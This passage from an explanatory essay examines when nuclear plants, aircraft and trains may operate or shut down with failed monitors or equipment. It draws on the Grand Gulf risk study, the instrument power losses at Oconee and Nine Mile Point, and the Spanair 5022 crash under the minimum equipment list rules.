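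Waiting also becomes riskier with time in a way that λt does not capture. A slow leak that starts on the first day of a wait, with the leak detector out, may still be growing unnoticed on the third, whereas operators would know if the plant had lost its feedwater. The expected time the plant spends with an unnoticed fault rises roughly with the square of the wait, so doubling the wait roughly quadruples it. Regular substitute checks prevent this growth by limiting how long a fault can go unnoticed. Whatever disabled the monitor may also have damaged equipment that the shutdown needs, which would raise q.

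### What a fuller study found at Grand Gulf

A decade after McGuire, the NRC paid for a much more detailed comparison. Mankamo and colleagues studied Grand Gulf, a boiling water reactor in Mississippi, using a method developed for a Finnish plant. Their report covers pumps and their supporting equipment, not monitors, and doesn't represent NRC policy.

They looked at two systems that a shutdown depends on. The residual heat removal system takes decay heat out of the reactor. The standby service water system carries that heat away from the plant and also cools other safety equipment. Each system consists of parallel sets of pumps and valves, called trains. Grand Gulf has three service-water trains and two trains that can remove decay heat.

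For each combination of failures, the researchers calculated the hourly risk for a plant that stayed at power and for one that shut down immediately. Shutting down raises the risk sharply at first, because the crew is changing the plant's state and relying on standby equipment. The risk then usually falls as the decay heat fades. When the risk for each plant is added up over time, the two curves cross at the break-even repair time.

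| Trains out | Core-damage frequency at power, compared with normal | Core-damage probability if the plant stays at power | Core-damage probability if it shuts down | Break-even repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 service water | 7.4 times | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ | about 3 days |
| 2 service water | 160 times | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ | about 3 days |
| 3 service water | 3,600 times | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 14 days |
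| 1 heat removal | 1.1 times | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ | about 2 days |
| 2 heat removal | 1.7 times | 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ | about 6 days |

The two probabilities are averages for one such failure, with a mean repair time of about 12 hours. Shutting down was riskier than waiting in all five cases, by a factor of two to seven. Given the uncertainties, the researchers did not think waiting had a very strong advantage for the service-water failures. They had left out fires and floods, which may threaten a running plant more, so the results may understate the risk of waiting. They had also left out most of the valve errors that crews make during a shutdown, which makes shutting down look safer than it is.

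The case with all three service-water trains out is the most troubling. A shutdown did not bring the risk below that of running for several days, because the plant had lost its main means of removing decay heat and was more likely to lose outside power or instrument air once shut down. Here σ was at first larger than λ. The risk of either choice also exceeded the 10⁻⁵ ceiling that industry guidance sets for conditions a plant enters voluntarily. Grand Gulf's specifications required a shutdown in this case, and the researchers thought the NRC should reconsider the requirement.

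A rule copied from the last column would perversely allow 14 days for repairs with three trains out but only three days with one out. Mankamo and colleagues warned that crews might then have a reason to declare more equipment broken when a single repair was running late. They recommended keeping three days for one service-water train out and allowing two days for two or three.

They also recommended that the crew judge by the end of the first day whether technicians can restore at least one train by the end of the second. If not, the crew should start the shutdown immediately and reach cold shutdown within 12 hours, instead of the 36 hours the specifications allowed. This addresses the (1 − r)q term in the break-even formula. The researchers particularly warned against a long repair attempt followed by a shutdown, because it exposes the plant to the risks of both. They opposed extensions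 near the end of the two days for the same reason.

When one service-water train is out and the others are untested, the crew may not know which row of the table applies. The researchers estimated that tests would find at least one more failed train about 10% of the time. For a repair lasting more than a day, they therefore wanted the crew to check the other trains by the end of the first day, preferably without a full test, because that might break something.

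The conclusion also applies beyond boiling water reactors. Mankamo's related study, *Technical Specification Action Requirements for AFW System Failures*, covers auxiliary feedwater, the backup supply to the steam generators, at four pressurised water reactors. The specifications usually required an immediate shutdown after multiple failures, but sometimes required the crew to repair one train immediately.

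### Stopping at hot shutdown

In its evaluation of the McGuire problem, the NRC noted that the case against shutting down might be clearer for a plant that was already in hot shutdown and had to continue to cold shutdown. The NRC eventually changed this part of the rules.

Taking a plant with an unrepaired fault to cold shutdown can add risk. A cold plant loses its steam-driven pumps, and connecting the shutdown cooling system gives the crew a chance to open the wrong valve and drain the coolant or stop the cooling. Most specifications used to require cold shutdown anyway, because their drafters believed it was the safest condition. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specifications* (2006) says that the agency and the plants recognised in the late 1980s and early 1990s that this belief was incorrect.

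The industry proposed new *end states*, the modes in which a required shutdown may stop. TSTF-422 covers 26 specifications at plants designed by Combustion Engineering and generally lets the crew stop at hot shutdown, Mode 4. TSTF-423 does the same for boiling water reactors, where hot shutdown is Mode 3 and cold shutdown is Mode 4. Both let the crew repair the fault while the plant is hot and then return to power.

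The BWR Owners' Group's *Technical Justification to Support Risk-Informed Modification to Selected Required Action End States* (2000) makes the technical case for stopping at hot shutdown in boiling water reactors. It cites the steam-driven pumps and the crew's ability to go to cold shutdown later if conditions get worse. It still calls for cold shutdown if the steam-driven systems have failed, the crew cannot control the pressure, or lower pressure would make the fault harmless. The owners also had a financial interest, since they expected each avoided cold shutdown to save 8 to 16 hours and $250,000 to $750,000, based on an estimate for Combustion Engineering plants.

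The NRC accepted the argument within limits. In general, the fault must affect a single train or one operating parameter, and the stop must be for a short repair. The industry asked to describe the maximum stay as "approximately one week", but the NRC kept a firm limit of seven days. The NRC's *Notice of Opportunity To Comment on Model Safety Evaluation* (2005) adds a condition for boiling water reactors. The crew must minimise the time spent above 500 pounds per square inch, and if that time exceeds 12 hours, the plant must assess and manage the risk.

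These limits help reconcile the new end states with the results from Grand Gulf, where Mankamo and colleagues found that hot shutdown was the worst place to stop with two service-water trains out. About 80% of the risk of changing state came from reducing power, before the plant reached hot shutdown, so stopping there avoided little of it. In hot shutdown, the plant was about twice as likely to suffer core damage as in cold shutdown, where the crew could also connect an alternative cooling system. With one train out, the remaining trains can still remove the heat, and the advantages of staying hot count for more.

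The end-state changes cover some monitors. For Westinghouse plants, the NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* lists leak-detection instruments and some of the instruments that start safety systems automatically. For two of the automatic functions at Combustion Engineering plants, the industry treated partial and complete failures differently. The crew may stop at hot shutdown if some equipment fails but the function survives, but must continue to cold shutdown if the function is lost. This distinction is sensible for a monitor because a surviving channel can still monitor conditions in a hot plant.

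### How permission to stop became permission to start

The new end states had an unintended effect on start-ups, which led the NRC to restrict route (a) of LCO 3.0.4. A crew in cold shutdown could have used that route to heat the plant to hot shutdown with the same fault and no risk assessment, because the specifications did not limit how long the plant could stay there. The seven-day limit for boiling water reactors was in separate guidance that plants had to promise to follow.

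The calculations behind the end states did not justify heating up a cold plant with the fault unrepaired. They compared staying hot with cooling down, making the repair and heating up again, and part of the advantage of staying hot was that the crew avoided both cooling down and heating up. That part of the advantage does not apply to a plant that is already cold, because it has already cooled down and would still have to heat up.

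The NRC noticed the problem while reviewing applications from individual plants, and in July 2009 it asked the industry to correct the template changes. According to the Technical Specifications Task Force's *Transmittal of Revised Risk-Informed End State Travelers* (2009), the correction was a note on each affected action that closes route (a) but leaves route (b) open. TSTF-422 had been available to plants since July 2005, so the gap had lasted four years. The drafters had apparently treated the new text only as shutdown instructions, although under LCO 3.0.4 the same actions also apply when a plant is starting up.

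### Departing from the rules in an emergency

None of these changes would have helped at McGuire, where the crew's difficulty was leaving full power. For such cases, the NRC relied on 10 CFR 50.54(x), which gives general permission to depart from the rules.

On 15 July 1982, five months after the McGuire event, the Commission voted 5–0 to publish the proposal (Chilk, 1982, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC's *Applicability of License Conditions and Technical Specifications in an Emergency* presented it as a clarification that plants may take reasonable action outside their licence in an emergency if, among other conditions, the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety. The final rule followed on 1 April 1983.

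A companion paragraph, 50.54(y), requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this is the lowest rank with the authority, so a more senior person may also make the decision. The crew can therefore act without waiting for a manager to arrive or for the regulator to respond.

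The NRC had asked the public whether the rule should specify when a departure was permissible. It concluded from the comments that detailed guidance was not feasible and would defeat the rule's purpose, which was to give plants flexibility in situations that are not always foreseeable. The McGuire evaluation gives two more reasons for preferring the general rule. Analyzing every combination of failures and plant conditions would be a large task, and many of the answers would be very close. Also, whatever waiting time the specifications allowed, the repair might still fail, or an upset might force the plant to shut down before the repair was finished.

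The first of these reasons is strong for rare combinations of failures. The second is weaker because it is an objection only to a fixed waiting time. Mankamo and colleagues later proposed a decision point that allows for a failed repair by requiring the crew to estimate early how likely the repair is to succeed. Their study took a great deal of work for two systems at one plant, which supports the NRC's view that nobody could do this for everything.

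The NRC suggested that plants might do well to anticipate such situations and apply for changes to their specifications, rather than leave crews to make decisions in a crisis that could be second-guessed afterwards. The Boiling Water Reactor (BWR) Owners' Group later took up the idea. For selected losses of a whole system, it proposed replacing the requirement to begin shutdown preparations within one hour with actions based on risk. But the McGuire question never led to a general revision. The NRC classed it as a matter of regulatory burden, not safety, and in 2011 decided to stop pursuing such issues.

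An emergency clause like 50.54(x) is also poorly suited to most monitor failures. If the instruments fail while the plant is running steadily, nothing visible threatens the public, and a senior operator would find it hard to call the situation an emergency. Yet the specifications may require the crew to shut the plant down within hours without those instruments. The crew would have time to follow a plan, but 50.54(x) does not provide one.

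## How does a plant shut down when its instruments fail?

LCO 3.0.4 lets a crew shut down with broken instruments, but the crew still has to find out whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether water covers the fuel. Crews at Oconee in 1979 and Nine Mile Point in 1991 faced this problem when they lost power to many of their instruments just as the reactor shut down automatically.

### Three and a half minutes at Oconee

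At about 15:16 on 10 November 1979, Unit 3 at Oconee, a pressurised water reactor in South Carolina, was at full power when the pumps that return condensed steam to the feedwater system stopped, apparently because of a technician's work on the condenser's level controls. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-29* (1979) describes what happened next.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:16:57 | With too little feedwater to cool the coolant, its pressure rises and the reactor trips. The turbine trips too. |
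| 15:17:15 | Fuses blow in an inverter, a device that turns direct current into alternating current for the instruments. An automatic switch fails to connect the backup supply. |
| 15:20:42 | Power returns after an operator reaches the equipment room and connects the backup by hand. |

For almost three and a half minutes, the control room's only working instrument for the reactor's cooling circuit was a pressure recorder, which presumably had a different power supply. The crew also lost most readings from the steam side of the plant, including those for the systems that remove decay heat and add water.

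The same inverter powered the integrated control system, which coordinates the reactor, the feedwater and the turbine. When that system lost power, the valves it controlled moved to preset positions that cooled the reactor. The crew therefore lost their readings just as the coolant's condition began to change quickly.

An operator who expected this cooling started all the makeup pumps and opened valves to inject more water, which slowed the fall in pressure. The coolant's temperature fell to 530°F (277°C), faster than the plant's limits allowed, but stayed at least 79°F (44°C) below the boiling point.

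The crew probably had less trouble telling whether the reactor had shut down than keeping the core cool. The reactor had tripped 18 seconds before the power failed, and the NRC's list of lost instruments includes those for coolant and steam, but not neutron detectors or rod positions. To keep the core cool, the crew relied on one recorder and their knowledge of the plant. That was enough for a few minutes, but a longer loss would have been much more dangerous because they had no water-level reading for judging when to stop injecting.

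### What the NRC demanded for each power supply

There had been earlier warnings before Oconee. In 1978, the year before its well-known accident, Three Mile Island had an inverter failure that depressurised the cooling circuit and started emergency injection. In January 1979, the NRC sent plants a circular about failed instrument power supplies.

Twenty days after Oconee, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-27* (1979) required all licensed power reactors, and several that were nearly complete, to review their instrument buses within 90 days. A bus is a shared electrical connection that feeds many devices. For each bus whose loss could affect the crew's ability to reach cold shutdown, the plant had to answer these questions:

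- What alarm or indication tells the control room that the bus has lost power?
- Which instruments and controls stop working, and can the crew still reach cold shutdown?
- What changes to the design does the plant propose, and when will it make them?

Each plant also needed an emergency procedure for the loss of each bus. It had to list the symptoms, alternative instruments on other buses, and the steps for restoring power and reaching cold shutdown.

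The bulletin covered ordinary buses as well as "class 1E" buses, which meet the NRC's standards for safety equipment. A review limited to class 1E would have excluded the inverter that failed at Oconee.

Two failures in 1984 tested these preparations. At Crystal River in Florida, a capacitor with the wrong rating failed and cut the power to one of two sets of instruments. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-80* (1984), the crew immediately recognised the false readings and used the other set to control the plant.

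At Rancho Seco in California, an explosion and fire at the generator damaged equipment. The plant then lost some of its power for about four minutes while technicians were restoring an inverter. Many instruments moved to the middle of their scales and the "power on" lights appeared to be off, so the crew concluded that they had lost all instrument power. They followed the procedure for a complete loss, which required them to start emergency injection. The pressure rose, and a safety valve opened twice, at about 140 pounds per square inch below its set point.

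The NRC judged that plants had improved significantly since the bulletin. But Rancho Seco's crew had followed a procedure for the wrong failure. An unambiguous display of which supplies still had power might have prevented this mistake. The plant's owner planned to correct the labels on the instrument panels and consider a quicker way to display the computer readings that did not depend on the lost supply.

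The bulletin's method also had a gap, because a plant could study the loss of each bus separately and still be unprepared to lose several at once.

### Thirty-four minutes at Nine Mile Point

Nine Mile Point Unit 2 is a boiling water reactor in New York State. On 13 August 1991 it was at full power when a fault in its main transformer halved the voltage on part of the plant's electrical system for about a fifth of a second. The reactor scrammed (its control rods moved rapidly into the core), and five uninterruptible power supplies shut off.

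Niagara Mohawk, the plant's owner, reconstructed the timeline in its *Safety Assessment Report of 8/13/91 Site Area Emergency Event* (1991). The company relied heavily on interviews, logs and written statements because the usual recording equipment had also lost power.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:48 | The transformer fails, the reactor scrams and the five supplies shut off. Two relief valves open to limit the pressure. |
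| 05:49 | The crew turns the reactor's mode switch to "shutdown". |
| 05:55 | With no feedwater pumps running, the crew starts a steam-driven pump to refill the reactor. |
| 05:56 | The falling water level requires the crew to begin the emergency procedures. |
| About 06:00 | The shift supervisor declares a site area emergency, the second-highest of the NRC's four emergency classes. |
| 06:22 | Operators connect the five supplies to an alternative source by hand. Alarms and most displays return. |
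| 07:11 | The process computer returns. By about this time, the crew has confirmed that all the rods are in. |
| 18:46 | The plant reaches cold shutdown. |
| 19:43 | The emergency ends. |

For 34 minutes, the control room had no alarms, rod position readings or plant computers. The crew also lost the feedwater controls, the paging system and much of the radio system. Some recorders stopped at their last reading, so the average power monitors on the front panel still showed 100% after the scram, according to the NRC (1991). Blank recorders would have been safer because nobody could have mistaken them for working ones.

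Other instruments kept working because the safety-grade buses never lost power. The crew had recorders for reactor pressure and water level, and neutron meters on panels at the back of the control room. The NRC concluded that the crew could monitor every safety parameter except the rod positions.

As reactor pressure fell, pumps in the feedwater system began pushing cold water into the reactor. The water level rose above the range of the only working recorders and stayed there for about eight minutes. Niagara Mohawk later estimated that it had peaked 9 inches (23 cm) below the main steam lines.

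Nobody established that the two relief valves had opened until about four hours after the event began, so the plant missed a test that its technical specifications required within two hours of a valve opening.

### How the crew checked that the reactor had shut down

The crew had several independent signs that the scram had worked. Mays (1991), in *Preliminary ASP Analysis of Recent Nine Mile Point 2 Event*, lists three:

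- The scram pilot lights were off, which meant that the circuits had released the valves that drive in the rods.
- The tank that receives water from the rod drives was full, as it should be after the rods have moved.
- The neutron detectors for low power showed a falling count.

The neutron meters on the back panels had also dropped to the bottom of their scales. These readings were good evidence that the chain reaction had stopped, but they couldn't prove that every rod was fully in. Rod position matters later in a shutdown because cooler water slows neutrons more effectively and can restart the chain reaction if too many rods are still out.

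The rod position display had lost power, so the crew had to follow the procedure for a possible scram failure. They blocked the automatic depressurisation system, which opens relief valves so that low-pressure pumps can flood the core. This is a sensible precaution when rods may be stuck, because a sudden flood of cold water could cause a surge in power. All the rods were in, but the crew disabled an automatic safety function because they had no display to confirm it.

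After power returned, the displays disagreed about the rods' positions. One showed six rods not fully in, another showed 15, and a third, by the owner's later account, showed every rod in. To resolve this, the crew bypassed the automatic scram signals with temporary wires called jumpers, then reset the scram. NRC inspectors Beall, Menning and colleagues (1991) explain that the scram had driven the rods slightly too far, and that after the reset they settled into their normal fully inserted positions.

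The bypass lasted about an hour and a half, longer than the technical specifications allowed, although the emergency procedures authorised it. The automatic depressurisation system also remained blocked until 08:21. Because the display was missing, the crew disabled two kinds of automatic protection, each for a good reason.

According to Niagara Mohawk, if the power had not returned, the emergency procedures would have kept the plant in hot shutdown until the crew could verify the rods. The shutdown exemption would still have allowed the crew to go on to cold shutdown, but they would have lacked the information to do so safely.

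### Why five supplies failed together

An uninterruptible power supply converts the plant's alternating current to direct current and back, with a battery connected in between, so a brief dip in voltage should not affect the instruments. Each of these power supplies at Nine Mile Point also had a second source, called the maintenance supply, and a control circuit that selected between the two sources.

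In the five units that failed, the control circuit normally drew its power from the part of the maintenance supply that the transformer fault had disturbed. The voltage fell low enough to trip the circuit, and a relay that should have switched it to the unit's own output did not act in time. The circuit then shut the unit off, even though the main battery could have kept supplying the instruments. The unit could not transfer its load to the maintenance supply because the voltage there was too low.

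Small batteries inside each unit should have powered the control circuit during the dip, but they had dried out. The manual recommended replacing them every four years, in a section separate from the maintenance instructions. Taylor (1992), in *Staff Actions Resulting from the Investigation of the August 13, 1991, Incident*, says that nobody had replaced them for several years, and that even four years was too long in the heat of the cabinets.

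The manufacturer had already corrected the wiring in newer units. Niagara Mohawk bought its supplies in 1981 and received a revised manual in 1985 that reflected the importance of reversing the connections, but the manufacturer never specifically told the company about the change. The five units had the same wiring and the same neglected batteries, so a single disturbance disabled them all.

Five other supplies kept working because their control circuits ran on direct current. Two of these supplies were safety-grade and three were not, so survival depended on how the control circuit was wired rather than on the supply's safety grade. Taylor warned that safety-grade supplies at other plants might have the same weakness.

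After the event, Niagara Mohawk reversed the connections so that each control circuit normally drew power from the unit's own output. It also scheduled the small batteries to be replaced every year.

### How close the plant came to core damage

Oak Ridge National Laboratory screens plant events for accident precursors on behalf of the NRC, estimating the chance that each event would have led to core damage. Mays's preliminary estimate for the Nine Mile Point event was 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 71,000, which is slightly above the 10⁻⁵ ceiling in the industry guidance. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick, Cletcher and colleagues, 1992) also lists the event among the 27 precursors for 1991.

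The calculation assumed a scram with no feedwater, no cooling through the turbine's condenser and no water from the control-rod pumps. It also assumed that one train of low-pressure injection was out for maintenance. In the most likely path to core damage, the residual heat removal system then failed.

Mays did not include errors that operators might make because information was missing, such as starting emergency measures for a failed scram when the rods were in. The analysis also used the usual probabilities that operators would fail to recover equipment, without adjusting them for the extra stress. The 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ figure therefore mainly measures the loss of pumps and cooling systems, and gives little idea of the danger from the missing displays.

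One assumption was also too favourable. Mays inferred that only one injection train was unavailable, since the crew used the others during the event. According to Niagara Mohawk's log, two were out at the start, and the crew did not finish restoring them until 08:10. Correcting this would probably raise the estimate, although some of the other assumptions were deliberately pessimistic.

### Should rod position indication have safety-grade power?

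In January 1992 Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the agency's staff to consider whether boiling water reactors needed safety-grade power for their rod position indicators, or another way to determine the rod positions. At many plants a single ordinary bus powered the indicators, and losing that bus could also make the reactor scram, so the crew would lose the rod positions just when they needed them. Taylor thought this might place an "undue burden and reliance" on operators. But the investigators had no specific evidence that other plants had the same problem.

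Post (1993) argued against an upgrade on behalf of the BWR Owners' Group in *Position on Use of the Rod Position Information System for Post-Accident Monitoring*.

Part of the argument was that an inserted rod stays in until an operator deliberately withdraws it, because the rod rests on a latch in one of a series of notches and the drive must lift it slightly before withdrawing it. The crew therefore needs to know the rod's position only briefly after a successful scram. Post also pointed out that operators use the indicators every time they move a rod, which reveals faults early.

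Post then worked through nine possible accidents and upsets, considering for each what would happen if the crew lost the rod position readings, and then if they also lost the neutron monitors. These five cases cover the range of results.

| Event | Effect of losing rod positions | Further effect of losing neutron monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine trip, all rods go in | The crew enters the failed-scram procedure but has little extra to do | Cooling to cold shutdown starts later |
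| Large pipe break, all rods go in | The same | The crew may inject boron unnecessarily |
| Small pipe break, all rods go in | The crew stops low-pressure injection before depressurising the reactor | The crew probably injects boron and lowers the water level unnecessarily |
| Main steam valves close, no rods go in | None | None |
| Relief valve sticks open, only some rods go in | The crew is less effective at inserting the rest | The crew may inject boron earlier |

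Post concluded that the unnecessary actions were undesirable but did not threaten plant safety, and that the owners had no reason to upgrade the indicators. When no rods go in, the crew can tell from the high power and must take emergency action whatever the rod indicators show. The indicators are more useful when a successful scram looks like a failure, or when only some of the rods go in.

The argument is convincing as long as the neutron monitors keep working. At Nine Mile Point the front-panel recorders had frozen at full-power readings, and the crew had to rely on meters on the back panels. Post expected a crew following the emergency procedures to use neutron readings to decide that cooling could begin, but Niagara Mohawk thought the procedures required the plant to stay hot until someone had verified the rods.

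Post also assumed that the rod indicators either work properly or fail completely. In the owners' experience, lights burn out and displays go blank, but the system does not show wrong positions while appearing to work. Yet at Nine Mile Point the displays disagreed about as many as 15 rods after their power returned.

Safety-grade power would not have resolved that disagreement, and a safety-grade supply could still fail if a control circuit had the same faulty wiring. A cheaper improvement might be to power the rod positions and the front-panel neutron display from sources that a single disturbance cannot disable, and to make it obvious when an instrument has failed. This would address what went wrong in 1991, though not every concern about accidents.

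### The minimum a crew needs

A crew can shut down the plant without computers or most recorders, but it must know whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether it will stay stopped as the plant cools, whether water covers the fuel, and whether heat is leaving the core. For each of these, the plant needs at least one indication that keeps working through any disturbance likely to cause a scram and through the loss of any single power source. The instruments also need enough range to follow a shutdown that goes badly, which the level recorders at Nine Mile Point lacked.

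In Taylor's account, the NRC's licensing reviews and the 1979 bulletin had already given plants a minimum set of instruments for a safe shutdown. At Nine Mile Point the instruments were mostly adequate, but the crew was less well prepared to use them. Beall and colleagues found no specific training on losing the alarms, and the control room had no list of what each power supply fed. Taylor adds that the operators relied on experience to restore power because the plant had no procedure for recovering from the loss of its uninterruptible supplies.

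The crew was also short of time and people. During the first 15 minutes, it had to follow emergency procedures, report the event and find out which instruments still worked. The assistant shift supervisor, normally second in command, had taken over as technical adviser, which added to the shift supervisor's work. Messages to and from the control room took longer because the paging and radio systems were down, and operators told Niagara Mohawk that working communications might have helped them restore power sooner.

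A procedure would have saved time by telling the crew which meters to trust, where to find them and how to restore the power. Niagara Mohawk later wrote instructions for restarting a failed power supply and trained all its operators to use them. Crews also need to practice the procedure on a simulator with the alarms silent and some displays frozen, because the crew at Rancho Seco had a written procedure and still chose the wrong one.

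Permission to shut down should depend on preparations made during normal operation. Before a planned shutdown with instruments missing, the crew should confirm that the minimum indications work and do not share a power source. In an emergency, the crew may have to shut down without that check, so the procedure should specify a mode in which they can stop if they can't verify that it is safe to continue.

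## When may an aircraft or a train move with a warning system out of use?

An aircraft at the gate and a train in its depot are already in a safe state. They don't need cooling as a shut-down reactor does, so an operator that cancels a departure usually loses only time and money. Airliners and trains have so many components that operators would constantly cancel services over trivial faults if everything had to work before departure. Aviation and rail rules therefore both allow some defects at departure, but it is hard to know what else a defect affects.

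### The minimum equipment list

Airlines settle most of these cases in advance with a *minimum equipment list*, which names the components that may be out of order when a flight begins. *Report A-032/2008*, which Spain's civil aviation accident commission (CIAIAC) approved in July 2011, describes how the lists worked at the time Spanair flight 5022 crashed at Madrid in 2008.

Each airline writes a list for its own aircraft, based on a master list for the aircraft type. In the United States, a board made up of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the manufacturer and the airlines writes the master list, and the FAA approves it. In European countries that had adopted common rules, including Spain, the organisation responsible for the design wrote the master list and the country of design approved it. The airline's national authority approves the airline's list, which may be stricter than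 the master list but never more lenient.

Any equipment that affects airworthiness and does not appear on the list must work. Pilots and technicians call this "NO GO" equipment. This resembles the old American nuclear rule, which banned start-ups with broken equipment unless an individual specification made an exception. The aviation authorities have no general route like the one the NRC opened in 2003, which lets a plant start up with an unlisted fault after assessing the risk itself.

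Spanish law sorted the listed items into four categories by how long a repair could wait. Airlines had three days to repair category B items, ten days for category C and 120 days for category D, while each category A item had its own limit. For category C, the count began the day after the fault was found, so an airline that found a fault on 20 August had until the end of 30 August to repair it.

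An item can also carry conditions. Technicians may have to do a maintenance procedure before departure, such as disconnecting the faulty part, or the crew may have to fly differently. Three items from the lists for the MD-80 family of airliners are relevant to the Spanair crash:

| Item | What may be out of order | Condition for departure |
|---|---|---|
| 30.8 | Heater of the outside-air temperature probe | No known or forecast icing on the route |
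| 34.9 | The probe itself and the thrust rating system | The crew works out the thrust limits and enters them by hand |
| 32.8 | The indicator that the parking brake is on | Technicians do a set procedure, and the anti-skid and take-off warning systems work |

Item 32.8, for example, allows an aircraft to leave with one warning out of use, provided that someone confirms that another still works. This is stronger protection than a repair deadline alone, because it rules out flying with both warnings out of use from the first flight onward.

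But a list can contain such a condition only if its drafters saw the connection between the two systems. For other combinations, the airline must rely on its staff's judgement. European guidance called for an evaluation of a defect's cause and of any hazard from a "combination of defects". However, the rules allowed either certified technicians to use the maintenance manuals to judge whether a defect seriously endangered the flight, or the captain to use the equipment list. The list is far shorter than the manuals, and CIAIAC noted that airlines make these decisions under pressure to depart. The captain can refuse an aircraft even if the list permits the flight, but that helps only if the captain suspects a problem.

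The list applies until the flight starts, which Spanish law defined as the moment the aircraft first moves under its own power to prepare for take-off. This moment corresponds to the mode change in nuclear operating rules.

### Flying a defective aircraft to a repair base

If the list does not cover a fault and no one at the airport can repair it, the aircraft cannot leave without special permission. In the United States, the FAA may issue a *special flight permit* under 14 CFR 21.197 for an aircraft that does not meet its airworthiness requirements but is "capable of safe flight". One permitted purpose is to fly the aircraft to a base for repairs or maintenance.

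The applicant must describe the route, the crew required, how the aircraft fails to meet airworthiness requirements and any restrictions that seem necessary. The FAA can require inspections or tests before it agrees. Airlines can also get a continuing authorisation for flights to a maintenance base, so they don't have to apply for each flight.

Like the shutdown exemption in LCO 3.0.4, a special flight permit lets a faulty machine move to a place or state where someone can repair it. The risks are very different, though, because a reactor crew that shuts down is moving away from full power, while an aircraft has to take off and land to reach the repair base. A ferry flight is therefore closer to a start-up, and it makes sense that the FAA wants details of the particular aircraft first. Landing is the equivalent of a shutdown, and a crew already in the air needs no permit to land.

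The regulation also allows permits for moving aircraft away from impending danger. If a hurricane is approaching the airport, waiting on the ground for the repair may be more dangerous than flying with the fault. The same reasoning applied at Grand Gulf, where shutting down the reactor that had lost its cooling water did not remove the danger.

### One relay with two jobs

Spanair 5022 left Madrid under item 30.8 with a fault that seemed minor. The fault may have been more serious because of how an MD-82 detects that it is on the ground.

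When the aircraft's weight compresses the nose-gear strut, switches close and send current to a group of relays, which are switches operated by electric coils. In the relay at position R2-5, one coil moves four separate sets of contacts together, and two of those sets matter here.

| | On the ground | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| Relay coil | Current flows | No current |
| Temperature-probe heater | Off | On |
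| Take-off warning system | Able to sound | Disabled |

The probe measures the outside air temperature and needs heat in flight to keep ice off. The take-off warning system sounds an alarm in the cockpit if the crew advances the throttles with the aircraft wrongly set up, for example with its flaps and slats retracted. The crew extends these wing surfaces to produce enough lift at low speed.

If the coil loses power on the ground, the relay stays in its flight position. The heater comes on when it should be off, and the take-off warning stops working. Investigators simulated this failure on a similar aircraft at Washington in October 2008 and advanced the throttles with the wrong flap setting. No warning sounded, and the only abnormal sign was a high reading from the temperature probe.

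The warning system gives no indication when it fails, and it is silent during a correct take-off, so a failure can go unnoticed for many flights unless the crew tests the system. In September 1987, after an MD-82 crashed at Detroit with its flaps retracted and its warning system unpowered, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had recommended a test before every flight. Spanair required the test only before the first flight of each day.

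### How the aircraft came to leave

Between 18 and 20 August 2008, the flight recorder captured six episodes of the probe overheating on the ground. None happened before the first flight of the day, so the daily test of the warning system never coincided with one. Crews recorded only three of the six in the aircraft's technical log.

A technician in Madrid and another in Barcelona looked into the fault on 19 August. The first did much of his testing from memory, while the second followed the maintenance manual. Neither could reproduce the fault. The manual had instructions for a heater that stayed cold in flight, but none for a heater that came on when the aircraft was on the ground. Its wiring diagrams showed the connection to R2-5. Neither man consulted Spanair's database, which recorded a similar case from May 2008 that technicians had solved by replacing that relay.

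The fault returned the next day as the aircraft taxied out for Gran Canaria.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:26 | With the probe reading up to 104°C, the crew reports a problem and leaves the runway. |
| 13:42 | The aircraft is back at a parking stand. Technicians confirm that the heater is on. |
| About 13:54 | A technician and his supervisor consult item 30.8. The technician suggests leaving with the heater's circuit breaker pulled, and the captain agrees. |
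| 14:12 | After the engines start, the captain interrupts a checklist just before its last item, the flaps and slats. |
| 14:22 | The first officer recites the final checks and calls "eleven", although the flaps are at 0°. |
| 14:24:10 | The aircraft leaves the ground. No take-off warning has sounded. |
| 14:24:14 | The stall warning sounds. |
| 14:24:24 | The aircraft hits the ground. |

Of the 172 people on board, 154 died and the other 18 suffered serious injuries. CIAIAC concluded that the crew lost control because, after a series of mistakes and omissions, they had not extended the flaps and slats, and because no warning had alerted them.

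The flaps had been at 11° during the first taxi, so the first officer probably said "eleven" because he expected to see it. Because the aircraft had returned to the stand, the crew had to set it up a second time, late and in a hurry. Spanair had authorised a replacement aircraft, but the crew chose to wait for the technicians' verdict.

The technicians had met the condition in item 30.8, since the sky was clear, the temperature was 28°C and nobody expected ice. That condition makes sense for a heater that stays cold, because a cold probe is dangerous only if ice can form on it. But this heater's actual fault was that it was hot at the wrong time, which could mean that part of the aircraft was operating as if it were already flying. Pulling the breaker left the heater cold, which was the fault the list described.

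It also removed the only visible symptom. If the heater had still been on, the crew would have seen another high reading while taxiing out. The same breaker also powered the thrust rating panel, so the crew lost the automatic throttle for take-off. Item 34.9 covered that loss, but the technicians used only item 30.8. The first officer returned several times to the missing automatic throttle when the crew most needed to catch their own mistake, and in CIAIAC's view this took up much of his attention.

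### What the relay tests could show

The investigators considered it possible that one broken relay both heated the probe and silenced the warning, but they could not prove it.

The investigators recovered the relay from the wreckage and examined it three times. In June 2009 it behaved abnormally when it warmed up, but this fault would not have heated the probe. In October 2010, after technicians removed pieces of wire still attached to its contacts, it worked within its specifications. In March 2011 the investigators found that two contacts in the heater circuit had melted together at some point and later separated. They could not tell whether this had happened once or several times, or whether the contacts had last separated before, during or after the crash.

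The melted contacts are a good explanation for the hot probe. Weakly joined contacts could separate as the aircraft vibrated, which would explain why the fault disappeared whenever technicians looked for it. But the melted contacts do not explain why the take-off warning did not sound. When the investigators clamped the heater contacts together, the relay's other contacts, including those for the warning, still moved normally.

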